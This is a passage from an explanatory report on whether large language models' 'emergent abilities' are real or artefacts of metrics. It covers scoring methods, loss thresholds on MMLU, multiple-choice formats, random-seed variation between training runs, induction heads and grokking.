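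Token edit distance is a good example of an arbitrary rule. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but loses very little credit, because only one digit is wrong. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the mirage paper, told Quanta Magazine that partial credit shows how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. His description is accurate, but it differs from the magazine's own illustration, in which 376 is a better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. By edit distance, 376 and 978 are equally good, since each differs from the correct answer, 378, by one digit.

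Token edit distance also depends on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Some newer models have a single token for a number such as 147, according to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models add. A three-digit answer can then be a single token, which is either right or wrong, so token edit distance gives no more partial credit than exact match.

Partial credit can be a good measure of whether a model is improving even if it is a poor measure of whether an answer is useful. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. A coach needs to know the height to track the athlete's progress, even though only clearing the hurdle counts in the race.

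Many practical tasks are similarly all-or-nothing. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and an error early in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it. For these tasks, p^L describes a real feature of the work. If a model's p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its users will experience a sudden improvement, even if the number of wrong tokens falls only gradually.

### Whether a smooth metric gives advance warning

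In his second reply, Wei writes that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could be used to predict a larger model's exact-match score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that she considers the abilities still unpredictable because the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump or when.

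The scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check. Taking logarithms of the exact-match formula gives

−ln(exact match) = L × loss.

If the loss follows the power law in Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the negative natural logarithm of the exact-match score must follow a power law too, however long the answers are. The exact-match score is 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, which gives negative logarithms of 4.61 and 2.53. A power law through these two points reaches 0.24 at 175 billion parameters, which corresponds to an exact-match score of 79%, compared with the actual score of 80%.

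Extending a straight line through 1% and 8%, on the logarithmic size axis that such charts use, would instead have given a forecast of about 35%.

The agreement is partly luck. Rounding in the two small scores alone allows forecasts from 68% to 88%, and it is easy to find a formula that works when the answer is already known. The calculation also needs two models that score reliably above zero. But it suggests that the small GPT-3 models contained much more information about the large one than was apparent from their low scores.

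Researchers have since made such forecasts more systematic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that measures small models' very low success rates precisely enough to predict how likely a larger model is to solve a given problem. Wei's objection was fair in 2023 but no longer holds for every task.

Performance on multiple-choice questions has proved harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The results qualify earlier work by three of them, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

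The 2024 study followed the probability of the right answer through each stage of scoring. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of that probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer was then compared only with the other options listed, the share fell to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

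The cause is the probability the model gives to the wrong options. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that are not on the list, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%, so it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right option five times the probability that the small model did. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting both probabilities.

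Switching to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but the 2024 study calls that metric "insufficient for recovering predictability". Scores can change smoothly across existing models and still be hard to predict for a model that hasn't been built yet.

Windows on Theory also argues that even someone who can predict the loss perfectly may not know how to divide a complex task into simple steps with predictable success rates, especially before any model has solved it. The steps are obvious for addition, but for a new kind of scientific problem or computer attack, people might recognise them only after a model has succeeded.

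### Wei's other replies

Some critics had attributed the apparent jumps to the charts' logarithmic axis for scale, on which each equal step multiplies the size by the same factor. Such an axis can make a steady curve look like a sudden bend. Wei redrew the arithmetic chart with an ordinary axis and still found a spike between GPT-3's models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic axis because developers multiply model sizes when they scale up. PaLM, for instance, has three sizes, with each step up about eightfold.

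Others had argued that the curve would be smooth if there were enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepts this as reasonable in theory, since nobody expects one extra parameter to turn failure into success. But Wei argues that scores would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. This defends the claim that the rise is unpredictable but gives up much of the claim that it is sharp.

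Finally, he argues that smooth improvement on some tasks does not establish it for all. When LaMDA models converted text from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, even the loss had a kink at the model size where the score rose sharply. A formula that assumes a smooth loss cannot explain that kink. Wei and colleagues had also tried every metric BIG-bench offered on three tasks with written answers, including several that give partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, likewise told Quanta Magazine that not all jumps are a mirage.

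### What remains of the 2022 claim

Schaeffer and colleagues write in the published paper that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities". They also softened their conclusion before publication. In the preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but in the final version they call it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

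Schaeffer made a bolder claim in public, saying in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". That does not follow from the experiments, because seeing an ability coming requires someone to test for it in smaller models, with a suitable metric and enough questions, before the larger model exists. The researchers ran their tests on two kinds of arithmetic problem that GPT-3 was already known to solve.

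The 2022 definition of an emergent ability, one not present in smaller models but present in larger ones, holds for arithmetic only in a weaker sense. Small GPT-3 models could not usefully add three-digit numbers, and the largest one could. But the small models' success rate was merely too low for a short test to detect, and the ability had been growing with model size. The comparison with freezing water fits the sudden jump in the exact-match score, but not the gradual rise in the chance of getting each digit right.

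The claim about prediction also needs narrowing. Wei and colleagues were right that extrapolating from small models' near-zero accuracy scores would not have revealed the jump. But this doesn't rule out predicting it from other measurements of small models, and for addition the evidence now suggests that this was possible.

Wei's side still has a practical point, because a person who relies on a model's arithmetic cares about exact answers, and accuracy measured that way improved abruptly. It can also cite tasks on which jumps persist under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

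*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that researchers who want to claim emergence replace exact match with a continuous score where possible, vary the prompts, separate easy questions from hard ones, and look for signs of progress inside the model before the visible jump. Wei and colleagues had already tried a continuous score, the loss, on modified arithmetic. The loss improved even among models that got almost every answer wrong, but its curve also bent at the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

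Better metrics have not made most scores predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. The other 28 included tasks on which scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) draws on this result and concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce but not eliminate such irregularities.

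### Smaller models that can add

The threshold of 13 billion parameters no longer holds. *Modular Arithmetic* tested several newer models that had no post-training on simple addition. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 100% right, OLMo 2 with 7 billion got 99%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion got 98.5%. All three have fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that scored 8% on three-digit sums.

Measured by compute, the threshold may not have moved at all. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The first generation of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, included models with 7 billion parameters and at least 2 trillion training tokens, which gives

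6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about four times the 2 × 10²² FLOP at which GPT-3 began to add.

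## The MMLU knowledge test and the loss threshold

Wei and colleagues found that small models scored about as well as random guessing on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) test, while large ones did much better. Exact match can make arithmetic scores jump because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but that doesn't explain the MMLU result, since the test's answers are single letters.

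MMLU has 14,042 questions spread unevenly over 57 subjects, and testers often put up to five solved questions in the prompt, according to *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024). The questions come from exams at different levels of education, according to *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025), and some are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

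Wei and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families. Models with about 10 billion parameters (10²² FLOP) or fewer did no better than guessing when scores were averaged across all subjects. Those with 70 to 280 billion parameters (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) scored well above chance. The researchers found this striking because it could mean that a model needs this scale to answer knowledge questions in many subjects, unless it can look things up.

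Neither of the main explanations for the arithmetic jump works here. Each answer is one token, so errors can't accumulate (p^L is p when L is 1). The test is also long enough to show small improvements. With 14,042 questions, a model that guesses will almost always score within one percentage point of 25%. A model that knows 4% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 28%, which is easy to distinguish from guessing alone.

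But each answer is still marked either right or wrong, and scores could rise gradually across the gap between the two groups of models, which differ at least thirtyfold in compute.

### Plotting scores against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, filled this gap with their own models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They doubted that size was the right measure because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, thanks to more training text and better filtering. They therefore plotted scores against pre-training loss, which reflects both a model's size and how much text it has learned from.

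The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch, using the same mixture of text (four parts English to one part Chinese), the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the same network design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy, or checkpoint, of each about every 43 billion tokens, for roughly 200 checkpoints in total. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. They ran each of these to completion because developers shrink the parameter adjustments towards the end of a run, so a half-trained model can differ from one that has finished a shorter run.

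The researchers tested the models on twelve benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb:

- MMLU;
- C-Eval, a similar collection of Chinese exam questions;
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

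A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%, on a geometric average. Models of different sizes scored nearly the same at the same loss. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four benchmarks.

The scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so MMLU resembles the crossword clues more than the chess puzzles in the invented table at the start of this report. But someone who looked only at the flat part of the curve could not tell where the rise would begin.

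Du and colleagues were surprised that four different benchmarks had the same threshold. They suggested that these four were harder than the other eight, but did not explain why difficulty should produce a flat stretch rather than slow progress. A study by Gu and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues review, may explain it. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found that models below a certain size memorised almost none of them. The same happened when the biographies made up too small a share of the text, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the loss most, so a model may not learn rare facts until it has learned more common patterns.

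### The same result with continuous scores

Du and colleagues then tested whether all-or-nothing marking had created the threshold. The threshold remained when they rescored the MMLU and C-Eval answers using two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score.

For N questions with four options each, their Brier score is

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)²,

where pᵢⱼ is the model's probability for option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is always certain of A gets 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. Neither has learned anything about the questions, yet the first has half the Brier score of the second.

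The Brier score fell before the models reached the loss threshold, but only towards 0.75. The models were becoming less confident in their guesses, and their answers were no better than those of a model that ignores the question.

Du and colleagues also used this to reply to the mirage paper of 2023, in which jumps by Google's LaMDA models disappeared when measured by the Brier score. They suspect that the paper's charts divide the score by the number of options. Guessing would then give 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth curve would not show that the smaller models had made progress on the tasks. This reply depends on whether they are right about the scaling, but they are right that a falling Brier score is evidence of an ability only if it is below the value for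 guessing.

### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If η is the threshold and chance counts as zero, the score is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where f rises as the loss L falls.

The older definition by size follows from this one. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞, N₀ and α are constants. The loss is below η once

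N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Suppose, with invented constants, that L∞ = 1.7, N₀ is 1 billion and α = 1/3. To get its loss below a threshold of 2.2, a model needs more than 1 billion × 0.5^(−3) = 8 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.6, it needs only about 4.6 billion. The ability appears in a smaller model even though the loss threshold is the same, which is how a 13-billion-parameter model can do better than GPT-3.

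The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so losses from different developers are not directly comparable. For example, two models might give a text the same total probability, with a total penalty of 3,000. If one tokenizer divides the text into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, the losses are 2.5 and 2.0, on opposite sides of the 2.2 threshold, though the models predict the text equally well. Repetitive text also gives a lower loss because it is easier to predict. The researchers suggest comparing models on a shared public text with a correction for the tokenizer.

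The researchers read losses and scores for Meta's LLaMA models from published charts and found that models of different sizes mostly followed the same curve. But those charts covered question answering and common sense, so the comparison did not test the threshold on exams or mathematics problems.

Even on the same text with the same tokenizer, equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. Elhady and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further to adapt it to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. One version was trained on only the new language, and the other on a mix that included 20% English. Both ended with almost the same loss in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's scores never rose sharply.

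The version without English had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Its parameters had also moved much further from their starting values. Including English in only the first 10% of training was enough to prevent the damage. The two models had similar loss on Basque text, so a developer who relied on that measure would have considered them equal.

### How the wrong options affect a score

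Du and colleagues count a model as able to answer a question only if it can tell the right option from the wrong ones. Pre-training loss predicts this poorly because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in a 2024 study.

Two invented questions, one asking for the capital of Peru and the other for the capital of Australia, show the effect. Each of three models completes the sentence "The capital is" and gives the right city the same probability for both questions. The most tempting wrong option is Quito for Peru and Sydney for Australia. The other two wrong options get 1% each, and words outside the four options get the rest.

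| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right city, both questions | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Loss on the right city | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Quito | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Peru: answer | right | right | right |
| Peru: Brier score | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sydney | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Australia: answer | wrong | wrong | right |
| Australia: Brier score | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

The loss on the right city falls by 1.1 at each step for both questions. All three models get Peru right, but only the large model gets Australia right. The Brier score doesn't remove the jump. To calculate it, the testers first divide each option's probability by the total for all four options:

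share of the right option = p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + p(wrong₃)].

For Australia, the right option's share is 29% in the small model, 32% in the medium model and 52% in the large one. It barely rises between the small and medium models because the medium model has learned that both Canberra and Sydney fit the sentence. Nobody would forecast the large model's success from the small and medium models' Brier scores.

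Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together. For a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude, and these differences do not cancel out over a large test. Shifting probability from one very unlikely option to another does not affect the score, but shifting it to a close competitor of the right option can make the model's answer wrong. The researchers leave open whether anyone can predict the probabilities of the wrong options for each question.

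Scores on different questions can also improve at different times. Wu and Lo, in another study that Berti and colleagues review, sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models became larger, scores on hard questions fell and then rose. Scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. These changes cancelled out for a while, so the average score stayed flat. One possible explanation for the fall on hard questions is that the models increasingly chose a plausible wrong option.

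This mechanism explains why the score can be irregular when the loss is smooth, but not why the average stays at chance for so long. It also doesn't explain why four benchmarks, including GSM8K, which has no answer options, start to improve at the same loss.

### Knowing the answer but not the letter

Small models may be able to work out some of the answers but not select the matching letters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes two steps in answering a multiple-choice question. Asked what colour corn is, a model must first arrive at "yellow" and then find the letter next to it. A model that can't do the second step will score at chance, however well it does the first.

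A cloze test avoids the letters by showing the model only the question. The testing program then calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option as a continuation, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared the formats on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. When models answered with letters, MMLU scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, even under the Brier score. In the cloze format, scores improved more smoothly and predictably, even though the researchers still marked each answer as either right or wrong.

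They also made the opposite change to two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format. ARC consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the continuation of a situation that makes sense. Adding letters to the answer choices did not change the knowledge that the questions required, but both benchmarks then showed an emergent pattern too, and it remained when the researchers used the Brier score.

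In a third experiment, they gave the older models practice on questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. To find the point at which scores leave chance, they fitted the formula

A = r + α × max(0, log C − c),

where A is accuracy, r is the score for guessing, C is training compute, α is the slope of the rise and c is the point at which it begins.

| | Before practice | After 64,000 practice questions |
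|---|---|---|
| Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | about 10²² FLOP | about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Pythia model of that scale | 6.9 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Variation explained by a straight line (R²) | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The practice lowered the threshold by a factor of about 17. By a rough estimate, 64,000 questions contain 20 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 300 billion tokens each Pythia model had trained on. That could teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but it could hardly teach 57 subjects. The practice questions may have taught the models some useful facts, and a model just past the new threshold still gets most answers wrong. But the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that models need 70 billion parameters before they know any of the material on MMLU.

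The format also explains why newer models score higher on MMLU at the same training compute. Models from after November 2023 scored about seven points higher than older ones, but the advantage disappeared in the cloze format or when all the models had the same practice. From late 2023, some developers began adding instructions and question-and-answer material to their pre-training text, so their models' ability to answer exam questions is less of an unintended by-product than GPT-3's was.

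Lettered options can improve the accuracy of a model that is able to use them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that OpenAI's Codex generally answered more accurately with lettered options than in the cloze format. Lettered options may therefore make the MMLU curve steeper, by understating small models' knowledge and raising large models' scores. Researchers were still studying which format is best in 2026, when *Models Know Models Best* compared the two on 22 models.

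Du and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. Their prompts for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, were similar to those for MMLU, but scores on RACE improved from the start. GSM8K requires a number rather than a letter, yet it had the same threshold as MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice also lowers the point of emergence on GSM8K, but their roughly 600,000 practice problems could have taught the models mathematics as well as the format. The letter format therefore probably accounts for much of the MMLU threshold, but not for GSM8K's. Rescoring Du and colleagues' checkpoints in the cloze format would show how much of the MMLU threshold remains.

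### In-context learning as a rival explanation

Lu and colleagues (2023) claimed more broadly that most supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Few-shot prompting relies on in-context learning, so a model that solves a reasoning problem after seeing several solved ones may have learned to follow the examples rather than to reason.

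Lu and colleagues tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, according to Berti and colleagues. Earlier studies had often combined several aids, so Lu and colleagues separated the effects of worked examples, post-training on instructions, and chain of thought. Without worked examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can recall from memory. The other tested grammar with nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language but little reasoning.

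Post-training on instructions generally improved scores. Lu and colleagues concluded that the abilities that appeared to require reasoning depended on in-context learning, and they did not take the improvement as evidence of reasoning.

Elhady and colleagues' Basque experiment supports part of this account, since the model that lost its in-context learning also failed to improve on the tests. Du and colleagues' results fit it less well. All four benchmarks with a threshold had worked examples in the prompt, but so did four of the eight on which scores improved from the start. If a sudden ability to use examples caused the threshold, the latter four should have had one too.

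Berti and colleagues reply that newer models call the 2023 findings into question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The 2023 models are therefore a poor guide to what later ones can do. But o3 is a reasoning model, so its score can't be attributed to scale alone. A fair repetition of Lu and colleagues' study would compare newer models of several sizes before post-training, with and without examples.

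Attributing an ability to in-context learning also does not explain how the model learns from the examples. Yang and colleagues, whose study Berti and colleagues summarise, studied how models with 2 to 72 billion parameters work out abstract rules from examples, such as ABA, where the first and third items match. Early parts of the network replaced the items with abstract variables, middle parts continued the pattern, and later parts turned the result back into a word. A simple program could read the variables from the network with over 98% accuracy, even for words it had not seen. Four versions of the older GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust form of the first stage and did poorly on the task. The ability to learn from examples may therefore be emergent, though GPT-2 also differed from the newer models in its training text.

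## Small models trained many times over

Developers usually train a large model of a given size only once. Each point on GPT-3's scaling curves, for example, comes from a single training run. But the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text are random. A number called the random seed fixes both, so repeating a run with another seed produces a different model. If such models differ in what they can do, a jump in ability between two sizes may be partly luck.

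A very small model may take only a few hours to train, so researchers can repeat the run hundreds of times, which would cost far too much with the largest models. They can also save copies of the small model throughout training, test each copy, and sometimes work out exactly what calculation the network performs.

### Runs that learn and runs that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, on two simple tasks. The first was adding numbers, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The second was counting from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. A model that has learned a general method should be able to handle the extra length. The researchers trained models of each size with 200 random seeds for addition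 and 250 for counting.

At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

For example, suppose a run scores 95% if it learns the skill and 2% if it doesn't, and the share of runs that learn it rises from 10% to 90% across six model sizes.

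| Size | Runs that learn | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 42% | 41% | 2% |
| 4 | 58% | 56% | 95% |
| 5 | 74% | 71% | 95% |
| 6 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average climbs by about 15 points with each increase in model size, although no run scores between 2% and 95%. A developer who trains one model per size sees only one run from each row. In about 44% of cases, the six scores will show a single clean jump, which may come at any of the five steps. In most of the others, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

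In the real experiments, the scores of successful runs also improved with model size. Zhao and colleagues could therefore produce either an abrupt curve or an almost straight one for the same task by choosing different seeds.

The researchers did find a real threshold. Models trained to count with a single layer (one stage of processing) were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sequences, however wide the layer was. For addition, highly successful runs first appeared abruptly at a minimum size, which was three layers when they varied depth. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger. A curve with one run per size can therefore make an ability seem to need a much larger model than it does.

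To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers replaced it with a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged over all problems. The runs still fell into two groups. This counts against the view that all jumps come from the metric, because the new measure has no cutoff that could turn a small difference between runs into a large one.

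### The same split in language models

Training even a modest language model from scratch 80 times is expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started with Qwen2.5, an already trained open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

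When practice questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

Guessing gives 25%, so a score of zero means a model did not name a valid option. The split was therefore mainly about the answer format, which fits the earlier finding that practice with lettered options shifts the MMLU threshold. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but the loss on the training text had a single peak. The shortcut is a rough substitute for repeated training, because all 80 runs inherited nearly everything else from the same original model.

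In a third experiment, researchers trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The example questions in training fitted both rules, and other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

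With mostly helpful sentences, models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most of the 80 runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The average score could also change suddenly, jumping from near 0% to 80% when the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%.

### Attention patterns and induction heads

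Explaining why one run learns a skill and another does not requires looking inside the network. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens up to that point, then mixes their information in proportion. These weights are the head's attention pattern. An even pattern averages the whole passage, while a sparse pattern concentrates on a few tokens. When the model continues "Anna put the key in the drawer. She later found it in the", a head that puts most of its weight on "drawer" is much more useful than one that spreads it over every word.

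Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one such mechanism at Anthropic. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable. It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it.
2. When A comes up again, the induction head finds the token whose record says A, which is B.
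3. It puts its weight on B and raises the probability that B comes next.

This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, roughly the first 1–2% of training for large models. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, measured as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

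The models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* once the word had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two experiments suggest that the timing was more than a coincidence. Ordinary one-layer models can't form induction heads, and they barely improved at using context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer could form them, the one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small trained models also removed much of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happened together, in some cases based on only 15 checkpoints.

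The ability appeared suddenly during training, but at about the same point in models of very different sizes. It is therefore not emergent in the 2022 sense, except when one-layer models are compared with two-layer models.

### Patching a pattern into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, extended this work in June 2026. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and 154 checkpoints per run. There were four tasks:

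- copying the last token of a string after seeing the string once in full;
- repeating a word ending, such as "tion" after "atten", from earlier in the text;
- continuing a numbered list;
- naming the right person at the end of a sentence such as "Mary and John were talking, and John gave a book to".

A run counted as having the ability once it gave the correct token the highest probability. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times. Larger models learned earlier on average, although every size had the same amount of training. The correct token's probability rose abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump did not come from scoring runs as pass or fail.

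The researchers then tested whether the model had been missing the right attention patterns. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it. They then replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the pattern from the later model and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for each head in turn, then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads where the change had helped most, all at once. This recovered most of the later model's performance.

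So the earlier model must already have had most of the other parts it needed. In the copying task, it lacked two patterns that work together, one pointing to the previous token and one to the token to copy. In the task with names, one head still gave a lot of weight to "John" before the jump and put most of its weight on "Mary" afterwards.

The test has three weaknesses. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success. The checkpoints were also close together, often 1,000 training steps apart, so the other parts could have formed only shortly before. Finally, each main test used a single prompt, while different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. The important heads did overlap between copying prompts, by 23% on average in the largest models, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

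### Why a pattern takes so long to find

To see what makes a pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known solution. The model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if the sum of a fixed set of three earlier bits is odd, and 0 if it is even.

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding two of the right ones doesn't help, because the third can still make the sum odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time the model found the right set for another position. The order and timing of these drops varied between runs with different seeds.

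When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the right bits, the flat periods disappeared and the models learned almost at once. In a harder version, where each new bit depended on eight earlier ones, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. In a second task, longer texts also lengthened the search, even when the pattern was simple.

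Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately, so more heads have a better chance of finding the pattern. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. But greater size did not always help, since models with more layers did worse than single-layer models on the 16-bit task.

### Grokking and hidden progress

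A much older example of a delayed jump comes from OpenAI's *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The team trained a transformer with only about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, like the hours on a clock. They used half of all possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The model got nearly all the training problems right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the test problems, it improved very little until 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly all of them right.

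The researchers called this delayed success grokking. Anyone who stopped after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the model could only memorise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a similar model that learned addition modulo 113. They found that it turned the numbers a and b into angles and added them as rotations around a circle. The score it gave to each possible answer c was approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form

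cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with a different whole number k in each. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines partly cancel out.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. One measure was the model's performance with only the five terms kept. Another was its performance on the training problems with those terms removed. Using these measures, they found three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

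| Epochs | Inside the model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | it memorises the training problems | low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | the rotation method gradually forms | low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | the memorised answers disappear | jumps to nearly 100% |

The model had thus learned most of the method before its test score rose. The last phase depended on weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorising the answers requires, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the models never generalised.

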